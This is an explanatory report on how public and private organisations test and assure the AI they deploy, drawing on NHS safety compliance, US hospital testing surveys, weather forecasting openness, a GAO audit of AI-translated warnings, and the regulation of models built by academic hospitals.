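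Oskrochi and colleagues estimate that more than 10,000 deployments have no documented assurance. They found 5,982 such deployments, 70.1% of those with full data, and extrapolated to the rest. At least two of the four researchers disclose that they have businesses providing clinical safety services, which could benefit from stricter enforcement. But people inside the NHS did not dispute the general picture. The chair of a council of clinical safety officers called the findings "alarming" but not surprising, according to Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

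Thirteen organisations, including one with 50 technologies, reported that all their technologies were fully assured, so compliance is possible. The low rates elsewhere suggest that a legal duty achieves little if nobody checks compliance. Both standards are under review, according to NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria*. Oskrochi and colleagues want outside enforcement and a central database of manufacturers' safety cases. The database seems easier to introduce, and it would let a small hospital read a manufacturer's safety case before buying.

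### How many hospitals test AI on their own patients

The best US evidence on local testing comes from a 2023 national survey of 2,425 hospitals, which Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs* in 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias.

Hospitals were more likely to test locally if they had higher profit margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. The hospitals least likely to test were therefore those with the least money and expertise, which may also find it hardest to cope when a model fails. Federal analysts reported higher rates for 2024, when about four in five hospitals tested for accuracy and three in four for bias. But a hospital that answers "yes" may have run a long silent trial or just looked at a few dozen cases, so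 these surveys are weak evidence of how good the tests were.

Hospitals can also follow voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The guidance, published in September 2025, recommends local checks for risk and bias, continued monitoring and confidential reporting of safety events. A hospital can ignore it without losing its accreditation.

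Public ownership does not guarantee good practice. In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI chat tools. Clinicians could use two of these tools with patient information, and the officials in charge had not coordinated with the health service's patient safety centre. The inspectors did not report how many patients, if any, had been injured.

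The department said in April that it had complied with M-25-21, but that concern remains. A doctor might use a general chat tool to summarise a patient's history, and the department could argue that the summary is not a principal basis for any decision. The memorandum's minimum practices would then not apply, even though a summary that left out an allergy could hurt the patient.

### What public and private forecasters publish

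In weather forecasting, the leading public centres are unusually open. ECMWF publishes its forecasts and scores, a list of its AI models' known faults, and the code and trained weights of AIFS, so another weather service can run the model on storms in its own region without asking permission.

Some private developers have been nearly as open. Google DeepMind released the code and weights of GraphCast, which NOAA then used to build its own AI systems. Google researchers also created WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark for comparing AI and physics-based models. But companies can change how much they share. When Google launched WeatherNext 2 in November 2025, it offered the forecasts through its cloud services without releasing the model's weights.

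Companies that sell forecasts usually have less reason to publish their methods or their worst results. Outsiders can still score the forecasts if someone saves them before the weather arrives. The firm ForecastWatch does this for public and private services, and has ranked The Weather Company as the most accurate overall in a report that The Weather Company commissioned. The result may still be right, but a farmer or an airline should check whether the comparison covers the places and types of weather that matter to them.

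This kind of check works much less well for hospitals, because only the hospital and its supplier have the scans and diagnoses needed to test an AI that reads mammograms. Disclosure therefore matters more in medicine, though medicine usually has less of it.

### Local governments that buy what they cannot inspect

Most emergency departments in the US belong to cities and counties, which M-25-21 does not cover. RAND's survey found that these departments often buy products that run on the supplier's servers. They therefore cannot examine the software, even if they employ someone who could understand it. Public records laws may not help much, because many let companies withhold trade secrets.

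The company One Concern sold software that predicted which areas an earthquake would damage most. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that an emergency planner for the city of Seattle had noticed a large Costco store with no damage estimate on the map. The software had missed many commercial areas because it relied largely on census data about homes. Rescuers who relied on the map might not have gone to a collapsed store full of people.

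The planner found the error by looking at a place he knew, without access to the code. A county can do the same by checking its schools, hospitals, care homes and largest shops on the map. This will catch missing buildings, but not a subtle error in how the software estimates damage to old brickwork.

Local governments can also bargain together. San José started the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and the group publishes standard contract terms and a fact sheet for suppliers to complete. A supplier may not mind losing one small county's business, but it will find it harder to refuse the same questions from hundreds of public bodies.

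### An audit of AI-translated weather warnings

About 26 million people in the US have limited English and may not know what to do when a warning is only in English. The National Weather Service has been using AI to translate some of its forecasts and warnings into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan. By December 2025, about a quarter of its forecast offices and the National Hurricane Center were taking part.

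The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the project in *Weather Safety* (2026). The weather service had a plan for expanding the translations, but it had not documented measurable performance goals, the resources it needed or the challenges it faced, and it had not updated the plan for the longer term. GAO recommended a new plan that covers all of these, and NOAA agreed.

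The audit's main finding was about planning, so it is not evidence that the translations are bad. Without measurable goals, though, nobody can say whether they are good enough. A useful goal might be for fewer than one in 1,000 translated warnings to contain an error that changes the safety advice by the end of 2027. To show that the goal had been met, bilingual reviewers would have to check about 3,000 translations in each language without finding such an error, by the 3 / n rule.

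GAO cannot force the weather service to follow its recommendations, but it tracks whether agencies carry them out, so the public can see what the auditors asked for and whether it has happened. A private forecasting company might have the same gap in its plans, but no auditor would publish it.

GAO also found that state and local governments sent most of their phone alerts, which can include evacuation orders, only in English between December 2019 and December 2024. Many of these governments may lack the money or staff to translate them. Better AI translation at the weather service would not make these local alerts readable to people who don't read English.

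### Whether public means better assured

Public failures are easier to find than private ones, so these cases don't show that public bodies are careless. NHS organisations had to answer freedom of information requests that a private hospital chain could have ignored. An inspector general can examine the veterans' chat tools, but no equivalent official can inspect a private hospital. Comparing deployers by their number of known failures would therefore penalise those that disclose the most.

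It is also doubtful that public duties lead to better assurance, because carrying them out requires staff, and public bodies are often short-staffed. In October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said that cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The official would let AI tools work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had strong risk management. That may be reasonable for routine computing tasks, but a hospital whose safety case relies on a doctor's review cannot drop the review to save money without writing a new safety case.

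Public agencies are also short of AI skills. Brookings found that the federal government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Contractors had helped to develop 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details, and an agency without specialists may have to rely on its supplier's claims. GAO reported that the agencies it reviewed were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so one office could repeat another's mistakes.

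Private deployers can often pay for better engineers and larger tests than public ones. They also face lawsuits, from which many public bodies are partly immune. The risk of being sued gives a company a reason to find faults before customers do, but also a reason not to write them down, because the documents could be used in court. A company may also cut a silent trial from three months to two weeks if a competitor is about to launch. Google had ample money and expertise when its earthquake alerts failed in Turkey, yet most people didn't learn how badly they had failed until more than two years later.

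A fair comparison would look at the same product in public and private organisations. The study of Epic's second sepsis model comes close, although it had a different purpose. Three of its four health systems are public and the fourth, Emory, is private. All four took part in a careful test, probably because they have researchers and good data. A small public hospital may have more in common with a small private one than with any of these four. Ownership is therefore a poor guide to how well a deployer has tested its AI, and a patient or buyer will learn more by asking to see the test.

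### Models built by academic hospitals

Some hospitals both develop and deploy AI. A university hospital might train a model on its own records to predict which patients will need intensive care, and never sell it. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks the government should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the plan.

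There are good reasons for a middle course between full device approval and letting a hospital assess its own model. A model trained and used in one hospital has less trouble with unfamiliar scanners and patients, and its developers can see what happens to the people it assesses. Full approval could cost more than such a project is worth, and the hospital might then keep using an older, less accurate score. But a team that has spent three years building a model is poorly placed to judge it, and one hospital has few cases of any rare disease.

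EU device law lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without going to a notified body if it has a suitable quality system and can justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. The hospital cannot transfer the device to another organisation.

US rules could start from similar conditions and add a silent trial, a reviewer from outside the development team and a public summary of the results. The limit on sharing is especially important because a model's developers can no longer watch every patient once ten other hospitals adopt it. At that point, the model needs much the same evidence as a commercial product.

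### Public and private deployers compared

| | Public deployers | Private deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Additional rules | M-25-21 for US federal agencies; rights assessments for most listed high-risk uses in the EU | Rights assessments in the EU, mainly if they provide public services |
| What outsiders can see | Inventories, audits and answers to information requests, often incomplete | Mostly what the company chooses to publish, a regulator releases or a court orders |
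| Who can investigate | Auditors, inspectors general and legislators, as well as regulators | Regulators, if the product or service is regulated; courts and insurers after harm |
| Reasons to test well | Legal duties and public scrutiny | Liability, reputation and customers who demand evidence |
| Common obstacles | Thin budgets, few specialists and dependence on suppliers | Secrecy, pressure to launch and, in small organisations, the same lack of staff |
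| What to request first | The impact assessment or safety case, with the test results behind it | Results from similar sites, and a contractual right to run and publish local tests |
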